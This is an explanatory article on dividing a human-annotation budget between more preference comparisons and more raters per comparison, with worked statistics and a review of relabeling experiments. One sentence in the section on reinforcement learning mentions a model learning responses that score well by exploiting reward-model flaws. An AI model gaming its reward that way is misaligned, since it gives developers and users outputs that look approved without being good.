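# Spending an annotation budget on more comparisons or on more raters per comparison

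## The choice and the terms it needs

An annotation budget is the money a developer of machine-learning systems sets aside to pay people to judge data. For language models, much of it pays people to read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model on these picks. If the budget covers 30,000 picks, the developer can collect one pick on each of 30,000 pairs of responses, or send 10,000 pairs to three people each. The first option exposes the model to three times as many requests and responses. The second catches some careless picks and records where people differ.

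The figures are realistic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge responses, and the data for this stage contained about 33,000 requests.

A comparison is one prompt (the user's request) and two responses, from which a rater picks the better one. A rater is anyone who makes such judgements, often called an annotator, labeler or worker in the literature. A label is one judgement by one rater on one item or comparison. Single labeling spends the budget on one label per item, while repeated labeling collects labels from several raters on the same item.

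### Collecting a comparison

A comparison starts with a prompt, often one that a real user has typed. A language model writes two responses to it. The rater reads both, usually with written instructions on what counts as good, and picks one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response is that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the first, and the dataset gains a record containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

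Raters are asked to choose between two responses instead of writing a good one themselves because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, people often find comparing much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is also rarely one correct text that a model could copy.

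The format of a comparison varies. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a tie, which forces the rater to pick a side. Most teams still reduce the answer to chosen and rejected before training. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but they all come from one person in one sitting, so they give much less information than 36 separate judgements. The team therefore kept all pairs from a prompt together as a single unit in training.

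### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually turn the comparisons into a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In most cases it is a language model whose last layer gives a single number in place of the next word. Nobody supplies the right scores. The training data hold only picks, so the developer needs an assumption that connects picks to scores, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

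$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, a rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting uses this formula to estimate scores from the raters' picks. For each label, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's pick. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty over all labels, so a surprising label affects the scores more than an expected one.

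If three raters judge the same comparison, and two choose A and one chooses B, the developer can take a majority vote, which replaces the labels with the most frequent one, here A. Or the developer can keep a soft label, the share of raters who chose each option, here two thirds for A. Taken alone, a comparison with that soft label fits best when the formula gives A a two-thirds chance, which means a score gap of about 0.69. With a single label for A, whether from one rater or from a vote, widening the gap always reduces the penalty, so no gap fits best. The gap stays limited mainly because the same network must also fit the rest of the data. Sharing a network is also why single labeling can make sense, since many similar comparisons, each judged once, jointly shape the scores.

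Lambert considers Bradley–Terry a useful approximation, not a law of nature. It is still used. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes relying on a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons with this formula. The formula's probabilities are ambiguous in a way that directly affects how to spend the budget. A 73% chance of picking A could describe either one rater who would pick A 73 times out of 100, or a population in which 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

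### From scores to behaviour

The reward model then scores the language model's responses to prompts in place of the raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the model in small steps. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, because a model that moves far can learn responses that score well by exploiting flaws in the reward model. A few tens of thousands of labels therefore influence responses to prompts that no rater has seen.

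*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, and a response's score depends on how much more probable it has become than it was under the starting model.

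### Counting the labels

Four letters describe how a developer has spent a budget. There are n comparisons, k raters per comparison, R distinct raters and m labels per rater. In a balanced design, where every comparison gets the same number of labels and every rater gives the same number,

$$n \times k = R \times m$$

Both sides give the total number of labels, one counted by comparison and the other by person. In the opening example, 10,000 comparisons with three raters each make 30,000 labels. Those could come from 100 raters giving 300 labels each, 1,000 raters giving 30 each, or three raters who each judge all 10,000 comparisons.

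The budget therefore leaves open how to divide the labels between n and k, and how to divide them between R and m. These two decisions are easy to confuse because "more raters" can mean a larger k or a larger R. For example, single labeling with 1,000 raters collects many people's opinions but only one label per comparison. The identity also measures the budget in labels, which can differ in price.

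Notation differs between papers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) writes a budget as N items times K responses per item, which matches n × k. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses m for the number of raters and n for the number of examples each one judges. In the InstructGPT paper, K is the number of responses in a ranking, not the number of raters.

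### Three kinds of repetition

"Repeating a label" is also ambiguous. It can mean giving one comparison to different raters, giving many comparisons to one rater, or asking one rater to judge the same comparison again (a same-rater repeat).

| What the developer repeats | What stays fixed | What the labels can answer |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, with different raters | The comparison | How far do people agree about this pair? |
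| One rater, on many comparisons | The rater | What does this person tend to favour? |
| One rater, on the same comparison | The rater and the comparison | Would this person pick the same response again? |

Labels from several raters on one comparison, repeat labels from the same rater, and one rater's labels on many comparisons cannot replace one another. If three raters split two to one, the split alone doesn't show whether the odd label is a slip or a considered opinion. Having the same rater label the comparison again might show which it is, but not what anyone else thinks. Many labels from one rater can reveal a habit, such as a liking for long responses, but not whether other people share it.

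The identity above also leaves out repeat labels from the same rater, because k counts different raters. If every rater judged every assigned comparison twice, the number of labels would double while n, k and R stayed the same. The timing of repeats also matters, because raters may answer from memory. To make this less likely, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, waited two weeks before having raters label the same texts again.

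### Rater error and lasting disagreement

Raters can differ for two reasons. The first is rater error, which is a label that differs from what the same rater would choose on average. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate it with the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. Tiredness or distraction can lead a rater to mark the claim true on one occasion and false on another, with no change in what the rater knows. In a comparison, a hurried rater might misread the two responses and pick the one that names Earth as the closer planet over the one that names Venus.

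Lasting disagreement is a difference between raters that would persist if each judged again with care. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a real dataset. The prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. A reader in a hurry and a reader who wants help deciding can prefer different responses without either making a mistake.

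Chew and colleagues put the distinction into symbols. For rater i and item j, they write the answer that the rater would stand by as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the reading that people share and $\delta_{ij}$ is this rater's own lasting departure from it. Momentary error comes on top and changes from one occasion to the next. A same-rater repeat gives a fresh draw of the momentary error and leaves $\delta_{ij}$ where it was. A new rater brings a fresh draw of both.

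Lasting disagreement can include factual mistakes. In another of their examples, a rater without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures. The rater is mistaken but would give the same label again, so under the definitions used here this counts as lasting disagreement with better-informed raters, and asking the same person a third time would not help. A count of split votes is not enough to distinguish lasting disagreement from labels that a rater would change if asked again.

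### Four things the labels could be for

How much a split vote matters depends on the target, meaning what the labels are meant to recover. The first of four possible targets is a true answer, which holds whatever the raters think. The second is the majority view, the response that most people in some population would pick. The third is the spread of views, the share of that population who would pick each response. The fourth is average benefit, how much better off people would be, on average, with one response than with the other.

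The majority view and average benefit can favour different replies. In a made-up case with the necklace prompt, six of ten people slightly prefer the short reply and gain one point each from getting it. The other four badly want the detailed reply and gain three points each. The majority view favours the short reply, with a spread of six to four, but average benefit favours the detailed reply because its gains total twelve points against six. There is no true answer in this case. More labels on this comparison would not reveal the size of these gains, because a plain pick does not record how much the rater cares.

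In the planets example, there is a correct answer, but most raters may get it wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward a confident response even when it is wrong. If most raters do this, more labels from the same kind of rater only make the wrong majority look more reliable.

Training still requires choosing a target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not yield a neutral "human preference". The fitted score reflects a rule for combining people's preferences, which depends on who gave the labels and how the developer fitted them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this when they described InstructGPT as matching the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as the central statistical problem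 when raters differ, and their list of possible targets includes scores for subgroups and individuals.

The best way to spend 30,000 labels depends on the developer's target. If the target is a true answer, a second or third rater checks the first, and the developer has to weigh that check against a new comparison about another fact. If the target is the spread of views, a single label can only show 100% for one response, so the developer needs either several raters per comparison or a model that pools similar comparisons. If the target is average benefit across a population, it matters a great deal who the raters are. If the same three people judge all 10,000 comparisons, every comparison gets three labels, but the data contain only three people's preferences.

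## What an extra label is worth

The calculation is simplest when the labels are meant to identify a correct answer. Suppose one response in every comparison is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability q. The developer can then calculate how much a second or third label adds and compare that with the value of labeling a new comparison.

### Majority votes

If raters are right 70% of the time (q = 0.7), all three of three raters are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation gives 83.7% for five raters and 87.4% for seven. So the first two extra labels add 8.4 percentage points, the next two add 5.3, and the two after that add 3.7.

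Adding a second label does not make a majority vote more accurate. If two raters each independently pick the better response 70% of the time, they both pick it 49% of the time and split 42% of the time. Settling the splits by coin toss adds 21%, so the total is still 70%.

With three raters, the improvement comes entirely from the comparisons on which they all agree. They do so 37% of the time, and are then right 93% of the time. When the vote is two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single rater, because the dissenting label cancels one of the other two. Recording only the majority label therefore loses the information about which results are more reliable.

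Returns also diminish with real labels. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each further vote on an item improved predictions of a panel's labels, using a logarithmic penalty like the one used to fit reward models. On IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations with emotion labels, the first additional vote cut the penalty by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. On two other sets of emotion labels, the second vote likewise cut the penalty by a third to two fifths as much as the first. In all 15 settings simulated with a fixed budget and the aim of covering many items, spreading the labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer.

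### Signal per label

The quantity 2q − 1, where q is the rater's accuracy, is a better starting point for measuring a label's worth than accuracy itself, because a rater who tosses a coin is right half the time. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect rater, and the number of labels a developer needs depends on its square.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why. Suppose a developer wants to choose between two rules for predicting the better response, one wrong on 10% of comparisons and the other on 20%. The only way to check them is against labels that are themselves wrong 30% of the time. A rule with true error rate e disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

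$$(1-q) + e\,(2q-1)$$

The two rules therefore disagree with 34% and 38% of the labels. Noise leaves their order unchanged but shrinks the gap between them from ten percentage points to four, a factor of 2q − 1 = 0.4. Because chance variation in a measured rate falls only with the square root of the number of labels, detecting a gap 0.4 times as large takes about 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels. The multiplier is 1.6 at 90% accuracy and 100 at 55%.

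The same factor appears in a general guarantee that Diochnos proves. If a developer has H candidate rules, one of which is always right, and picks the rule that disagrees least with the labels, its true error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ as long as the number of items with one label each satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(2q-1)^2}\,\ln\frac{2H}{\delta}$$

This makes (2q − 1)² a convenient measure of the signal in a label. At 70% accuracy, it is 0.16. A majority vote of three such labels acts like one label with 78.4% accuracy, so tripling the number of labels about doubles the signal, to (2 × 0.784 − 1)² = 0.323.

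| Labels per comparison | Accuracy of the vote | Signal per comparison | Signal per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.323 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.454 | 0.091 |

The result does not depend on the choice of 70%. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, show that a vote of three multiplies 2q − 1 by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. The signal can therefore grow at most 2.25-fold while the number of labels triples. They use this to prove a theorem about test sets for comparing classifiers. For training data, *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares using a single label per item with collecting enough votes on each item to make its label almost certainly correct. The total number of labels grows with 1/(2q − 1)² in both cases, and voting is slightly worse.

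Raters also differ in accuracy. Karger, Oh and Shah prove in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) that the number of labels each item needs for a given reliability scales with the inverse of the signal averaged over the crowd. If 40% of raters are always right and the rest guess, overall accuracy is 70%, but the average signal is 0.4, compared with 0.16 if every rater were 70% accurate. A plain majority vote cannot use the difference because it gives every rater the same weight. Karger, Oh and Shah's algorithm estimates each rater's reliability by comparing raters' answers and weights the votes accordingly.

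### When a new comparison costs money

So far, comparisons have been free and only labels have cost money. In practice, someone may have to write the prompt, and a model has to generate two responses. The cost of a comparison also includes any reading that someone does once for all the raters, such as checking that the prompt makes sense, but the time each rater spends reading the responses is part of the cost of a label.

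Let c be the price of a new comparison before anyone labels it, measured in labels. A comparison with one label then costs c + 1 and one with three costs c + 3. At 70% accuracy, the two options give the same signal per dollar when

$$\frac{0.16}{c+1} = \frac{0.323}{c+3}$$

which happens at c ≈ 0.97. Three votes break even when a new comparison costs about as much as one label. With a budget worth 30,000 labels and c = 1, the developer can afford 15,000 comparisons with one label or 7,500 with three. Multiplying by the signal per comparison gives totals of 2,400 and about 2,420. If comparisons were free, the totals would be 4,800 for 30,000 single labels and about 3,230 for 10,000 votes of three.

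The break-even price rises with accuracy, to 1.7 labels when raters are right 80% of the time and 4.1 when they are right 90% of the time, because accurate raters make few errors for a vote to correct. It falls to 0.6 labels when raters are barely better than chance. Below 0.6, a majority vote of three is not worth buying under these assumptions, whatever the raters' accuracy. Giving unanimous comparisons more weight than split ones recovers some of the information that a plain vote discards. At 70% accuracy, the best weights raise the signal from three labels to 0.37 and lower the break-even price to about half a label.

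*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) notes that the developers of leading models rarely disclose what they pay for annotation. It quotes a price of $0.67 per human preference label, which another team paid for Google Cloud's annotation service, and an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for an example that a person writes. At $0.67 each, 30,000 labels cost about $20,000. If writing a new prompt costs about as much as writing an example, a new comparison costs as much as 0.75 to 1.5 labels, which is close to the break-even price for raters with 70% accuracy.

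Many developers pay far less for a comparison, because they already have prompts from users and a model writes the responses. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each example that GPT-4o generated from an existing prompt. At that rate, two responses cost less than 1% of a human label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, took ready-made pairs of responses from more than 40 public sources. Their human labels took considerable work, since raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. When comparisons cost so little relative to labels, the budget is better spent on new comparisons than on extra labels for existing ones.

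Crowd workers can be much cheaper. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of explanations for what individual neurons in a network respond to, a rating of one image cost $0.004. Counting only the ratings as a cost, the researchers calculated how many raters per image would give the lowest expected error. For most budgets, the best number was two when they combined the ratings without a prior guess, and one when an image-and-text model supplied the guess. This suggests that cheap information from another source can replace a second rater.

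### Estimating an average

Sometimes the developer wants an average instead of a correct answer for each comparison, such as how often raters would prefer a new model's responses to an old model's across all the prompts users send. The comparisons don't need correct answers for this. Each comparison has a win probability, the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks the new model's response, and the developer wants the mean of these probabilities.

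The estimate can be off for two reasons. The sample may contain too many prompts that happen to suit the new model, and the raters who judged a comparison may not be typical. Write σ_b² for the variance of the win probability between comparisons, and σ_w² for the variance of single labels within a comparison. The second includes both rater error and lasting disagreement. With n comparisons and k labels on each, the variance of the estimated average is

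$$V = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

and the budget is

$$B = n\,(c_{item} + k\,c_{label})$$

More labels per comparison shrink only the second term of the variance, whereas more comparisons shrink both. To find the best k, solve the budget for n and substitute it into the variance:

$$V = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)(c_{item} + k\,c_{label})$$

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on k. One is kσ_b²c_label, which grows with k, and the other is σ_w²c_item/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

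$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_{item}}{c_{label}} \times \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

Survey statisticians have used this rule for decades. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, take the variance formula and its solution from William Cochran's 1977 textbook. In their surveys, a team travels to a neighbourhood, lists its households and interviews some of the women. Reaching and listing a neighbourhood cost on average 20 times as much as an interview, and women in the same neighbourhood gave only weakly similar answers, so the best number of interviews per neighbourhood was high, at about 23. McGill University's *Number of sub-samples and Sample Size* applies the same rule to weighing apples. If each tree costs $20 and each apple 12 cents, the best number is about eight apples per tree.

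Comparisons of responses usually have a much lower price ratio. For example, if half the comparisons in a subjective task have a win probability of 0.3 and half have 0.7, each is 0.2 away from the average of 0.5, so σ_b² = 0.2² = 0.04. A single label has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If a comparison costs twice as much as a label, the best k is √(2 × 0.21/0.04) ≈ 3.2, or three raters per comparison in practice.

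In an objective task, the win probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.95. Raters nearly always agree about a given comparison, but the comparisons differ greatly. Here σ_b² = 0.2025 and σ_w² = 0.0475, and the best k at the same prices is about 0.7. Each comparison needs at least one label, so the developer should collect exactly one. If comparisons cost nothing, the formula gives k = 0 for both tasks, which again means one label each. The table shows the variance multiplied by the budget in labels, so lower is better.

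| Task and price of a comparison | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective, two labels | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Objective, two labels | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| Subjective, free | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Objective, free | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.06 |

In the subjective task with costly comparisons, going from one label to three cuts the variance by more than a quarter, but beyond three, the exact number of labels makes little difference. In the objective task, the second and third labels mostly repeat the first.

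With k = 1, the two tasks have the same variance, because single labels from either task are an even mix of wins and losses. A developer who has only single labels therefore cannot tell which task is which, and needs a small pilot with at least two raters per comparison. For tasks like these, with wins and losses balanced overall, the pilot is easy to interpret. The correlation between two raters' labels on the same comparison equals twice their rate of agreement minus one. In the subjective task two raters agree 58% of the time, which gives 0.16. This is also (2q − 1)² for q = 0.7, so the signal measure for majority votes and the correlation that survey statisticians use are the same number here. Writing it as ρ, Aliaga and Ren put the rule in the form

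$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_{item}}{c_{label}} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

The rule also applies to designs with more stages. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) applies it to evaluations of AI systems that search documents to answer questions, using several attempts at each question and several reads of each attempt. Extra reads reduce the variance due to differences between reads, but the variance due to the choice of questions shrinks only when the evaluation includes more questions.

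### Raters are a sample too

The variance formula treats each label on a comparison as a fresh draw from the population of raters. That fails when the same people judge many comparisons, because each rater's habits carry over from one comparison to the next. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1960s under the name generalizability theory, which separates the error in a score into parts due to the people, the items and other conditions. If raters differ in how much they favour the new model overall, with variance σ_r², and each gives the same number of labels, the variance becomes

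$$V = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}$$

where σ_w² now leaves out the raters' overall tendencies. Only recruiting more people reduces the last term.

The rater term can easily outweigh the other two. Suppose 10,000 comparisons from the subjective task get three labels each, and raters' overall tendencies have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The first two terms alone give the average a standard error of about 0.3 points. If the same three people supply all 30,000 labels, the standard error is 5.8 points, and having them judge ten times as many comparisons would leave it at 5.8. With the same number of labels spread over 100 raters, it falls to 1.1 points, and with 1,000 raters to about 0.5. The rater term matters to a developer who wants to know what users in general prefer, though one who cares only about those three people's views can ignore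 it.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item make a comparison of two models reliable, and found in real data that the best number depends on what the analysis assumes about raters. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, the best number under one error measure was 40 when the analysis ignored how each rater behaved across items and 100 when it accounted for this. On a set of toxicity ratings, the best number rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis assumed that separate groups of raters handled separate batches of items.

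### When raters share mistakes

The majority-vote figures assume that raters err independently and that, on each item, a rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Karger and colleagues require only that raters' average accuracy exceed one half, but they also assume that all items are equally difficult. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) drops that second assumption and gives each item its own signal. An item that raters get right 55% of the time carries 1/64 as much signal as one they get right 90% of the time, so hard items can use up most of a budget.

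How much extra votes help depends on how errors are spread across comparisons, as well as on raters' overall accuracy. If raters are right 70% of the time on every comparison, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time. If instead they all get the same 70% of comparisons right and the other 30% wrong, perhaps because they share a misconception or a confident tone misleads them, a vote of any size is still right only 70% of the time. Dorner and Hardt use this extreme case to show that voting may bring no benefit.

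A mixture of the two is more plausible. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on four fifths of the comparisons and 10% of the time on the rest, which again averages 70%. Three votes raise accuracy from 85% to 94% on the easier comparisons but lower it from 10% to 3% on the misleading ones. Overall accuracy rises to 76%, and no number of votes can lift it above 80%. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) points out that majority voting fails to recover the true label once wrong labels start to dominate.

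Raters who all make the same mistakes agree perfectly, so a pilot that infers the signal from agreement would suggest that their labels are flawless. Shared mistakes don't show up in the variance formulas either, because they shift the average without adding scatter. To find them, the developer needs information from outside the group, such as an expert's answer or a source that raters can look up. Requiring a search for factual questions, as the Skywork protocol does, makes each label more expensive but can correct shared mistakes.

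If the target is the majority view, the second assumption mostly holds by definition. Karger and colleagues note that a developer can define the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would pick, which makes a randomly chosen rater more likely to be right than wrong. Raters must still be independent, because raters who discuss their answers or come from one narrow group can agree with each other while the wider population disagrees with them.

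## Experiments on relabeling when the goal is an accurate classifier

When new items are free, the calculations so far favour one label per item. They assume, however, that the developer has a fixed list of candidate rules and picks the one that fits the labels best. Practical learning programs work in other ways, and wrong labels harm some of them far more than others. Since 2008, crowdsourcing researchers have therefore tested the choice directly. They train classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories such as spam and ordinary email, on data with one label per item and on data with several, then compare their accuracy on new items. The items usually have a known correct category, so the researchers can count the errors.

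### The first experiments

By 2008, online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk had made it cheap to buy labels from non-experts. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) pointed out in *Get Another Label?* that preparing an item could cost more than labeling it. For example, to train a program that recognises whether two web pages describe the same product, someone first has to extract the product details from both pages.

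The experiments used 12 existing datasets with between 958 and 8,598 items and held back 30% of each for testing. A program simulated the raters by returning the correct label with probability p and the wrong one otherwise. The learner was a decision tree, which sorts an item by asking a series of questions about its features. On a dataset of mushrooms, the tree made no mistakes once it had enough examples if all its training labels were correct, and it learned nothing if each label was equally likely to be right or wrong. When label accuracy was between these two levels, adding mushrooms and improving labels both helped, but how much each helped depended on how many mushrooms the tree already had and how good their labels were.

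When raters were right 60% of the time and 100 mushrooms were already labeled, getting more labels for those 100 improved the tree more than labeling new mushrooms did. When raters were right 80% of the time and only 50 mushrooms were labeled, labeling new ones helped more. Repeated labels soon corrected the errors in the original 50, and after that the tree could improve only with more mushrooms.

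Sheng and colleagues then made each new item cost as much as three labels. Repeated labeling collected five labels per item, so each item cost as much as eight labels, compared with four under single labeling, and the budget covered half as many items. When raters were 60% accurate, repeated labeling produced the better tree on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other. The signal measure from the previous section predicts this advantage. A majority vote of five such raters is right 68% of the time, which gives a signal of 0.133 for eight units, or 0.017 per unit. A single label gives a signal of 0.04 for four units, or 0.010 per unit. The advantage of repeated labeling grew as items became more expensive.

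The extended study, *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), used eight datasets and 50 runs of each experiment, up from 10. It also replaced accuracy with a measure of how well the tree ranks items of one category above items of the other. On the mushrooms, with 60% accurate raters, ten labels per item beat single labeling even when items were free. The signal measure predicts the opposite, since ten votes give only about half as much signal per label as single labels. Part of the advantage came from the size of the dataset, because single labeling ran out of mushrooms after fewer than 6,000 labels while repeated labeling could continue. But Ipeirotis and colleagues found repeated labeling much better in this setting, so wrong labels must have harmed the trees more than the calculation assumes.

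They also compared majority votes with soft labels, in which the tree received a weighted copy of each item for every category that any rater had chosen. Soft labels did better on all eight datasets at 60% accuracy but made no difference at 80%.

### Flexible learners gain more from repeats

In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) asked why repeated labeling helps on only some problems. They simulated raters on 12 public datasets, with a budget of one label for every two items. For repeated labeling, they stopped collecting labels for an item as soon as one category had a majority. They trained a logistic regression classifier, which bases its predictions on a weighted sum of the features. When raters were right 55% of the time, repeated labeling produced the more accurate classifier on 5 of the 12 datasets. Those five had at least 100 features each, while the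 other seven had between 4 and 60.

Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by how flexible the learner is, and illustrate it with a program that has to learn who is a senior citizen. People's ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and anyone over 65 counts as a senior. Suppose that raters are right 70% of the time and label 1,000 people once each. If the learner can only choose a single cut-off age, wrong labels are unlikely to move its choice far from 65. A cut-off of 55 would classify about 100 people between 55 and 65 as seniors, although raters labeled roughly 70 of them as not seniors. A cut-off of 65 matches about 40 more of these labels. Each person has only one label, but the labels of people of similar age can be combined to estimate where the cut-off belongs. Labeling more people also helps to place the cut-off exactly, because some of them will be close to 65.

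A learner that can divide the ages into as many regions as it likes can fit every label, including the wrong ones, by giving each labeled person a separate region. A new person then gets the label of whoever is closest in age, which is right about 70% of the time. Labeling ten thousand people once each would leave the accuracy at about 70%, because each new label has its own chance of error and the learner never compares neighbors. If the developer instead collects three labels on each of 333 people, the accuracy rises to about 78%.

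The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of a learner's flexibility, is the largest number of items for which the learner can reproduce every possible pattern of labels. For a linear learner like logistic regression, it is the number of features plus one. Gisette, one of the five datasets that gained from repeats, has 5,000 features, and the budget bought only 3,000 labels, so a linear learner is flexible enough to fit every label, including the wrong ones.

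Lin and colleagues used a known upper bound on a classifier's error to calculate how to split a budget of 1,000 labels. As the learner's VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility) rose, the bound was lowest with fewer items and more labels on each. With 90% accurate raters, single labeling gave the lowest bound for the least flexible learners, and repeated labeling did for the most flexible. The split that minimises the bound may not minimise the error itself.

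They therefore also trained classifiers, on simulated items from two overlapping clouds of points. With 500 labels and raters who were right 75% of the time, logistic regression and support vector machines, which are both linear in their simplest form, did best with one label per item. Decision trees, random forests (collections of trees) and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with repeated labels, and trees gained more from them the more successive splits they were allowed.

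This also explains the early results, since Sheng and colleagues trained only decision trees. When Lin and colleagues replaced logistic regression with decision trees on the 12 public datasets, repeated labeling was nearly always better, but the trees were less accurate than logistic regression. A developer using decision trees would have gained more from switching to logistic regression than from changing how to spend the budget.

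### Middling raters and small budgets

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a vote of three improved the classifier most when raters were between 65% and 75% accurate, and votes of five and seven helped most at 65%. Lin and colleagues had expected repeats to help most when raters were worst. But voting makes the labels only slightly more accurate when raters are poor. If raters are right 55% of the time, a vote of three is right 57% of the time. The gain in label accuracy is largest, almost ten percentage points, for raters who are right about 79% of the time, and it shrinks again as raters approach perfection.

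The previous section found that a vote multiplies the signal most when raters are close to guessing, but the resulting signal can still be too weak to help a classifier much. At 55% accuracy, a vote of three raises the signal only from 0.010 to 0.022, and a decision tree with 500 labels learns little at either level.

The better strategy also depended on the size of the budget. Lin and colleagues trained decision trees up to ten questions deep on increasing numbers of labels. With 75% accurate raters, repeated labeling did better at first, but single labeling overtook it at around 60,000 labels. With 55% accurate raters, single labeling overtook it at around 4,000. With excellent raters, single labeling did better at every budget.

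The limit of ten questions helps explain this. A tree with this limit can sort items into at most 1,024 groups, and for each group it predicts the most common label among the training items in it. With 1,000 labels, many groups contain only one or two items, so a single error can determine the prediction for a whole group. With 60,000 labels, a group contains about 60 items on average, enough for the correct labels to outnumber the errors. The crossover comes earlier with 55% accurate raters because repeated labeling improves their labels less, so its initial advantage over single labeling is smaller.

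The two crossover points come from one kind of simulated data with 50 features, so a developer shouldn't read them as general thresholds. The simulated raters were also equally accurate and made independent errors. Lin and colleagues expect relabeling to be more useful when raters differ in accuracy, because overlapping labels help identify the unreliable raters.

Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022), in *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, trained neural networks from scratch on three image datasets and two datasets of names and technical terms in text, with 1, 5, 20 or 50 simulated labels per item. Single labeling gave the best result in all but one condition, even when raters were right only 30% of the time, which can still be far better than guessing when there are ten or more categories. Repeated labels did the most harm at the smallest budgets,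 where Lin and colleagues had found them most useful.

The two findings are compatible. Lin and colleagues' trees were flexible enough to copy errors from a small dataset, but had enough items to learn a simple pattern once the labels improved. Shimizu and Wakabayashi's networks also had to learn what images look like from the labelled items. With 6,000 labels at 50 per image, they had 120 handwritten digits, about 12 of each. A small budget is therefore better spent on repeat labels when errors are the main obstacle, and on new items when the learner has seen too few examples.

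### Pretrained language models

Most current text classifiers start from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of unlabeled text. The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on labeled items. Shimizu and Wakabayashi included one such model, BERT, which they fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In most conditions, its results hardly changed whether they collected one label per review or 20. With 20, BERT trained on a twentieth as many reviews, but the labels were better.

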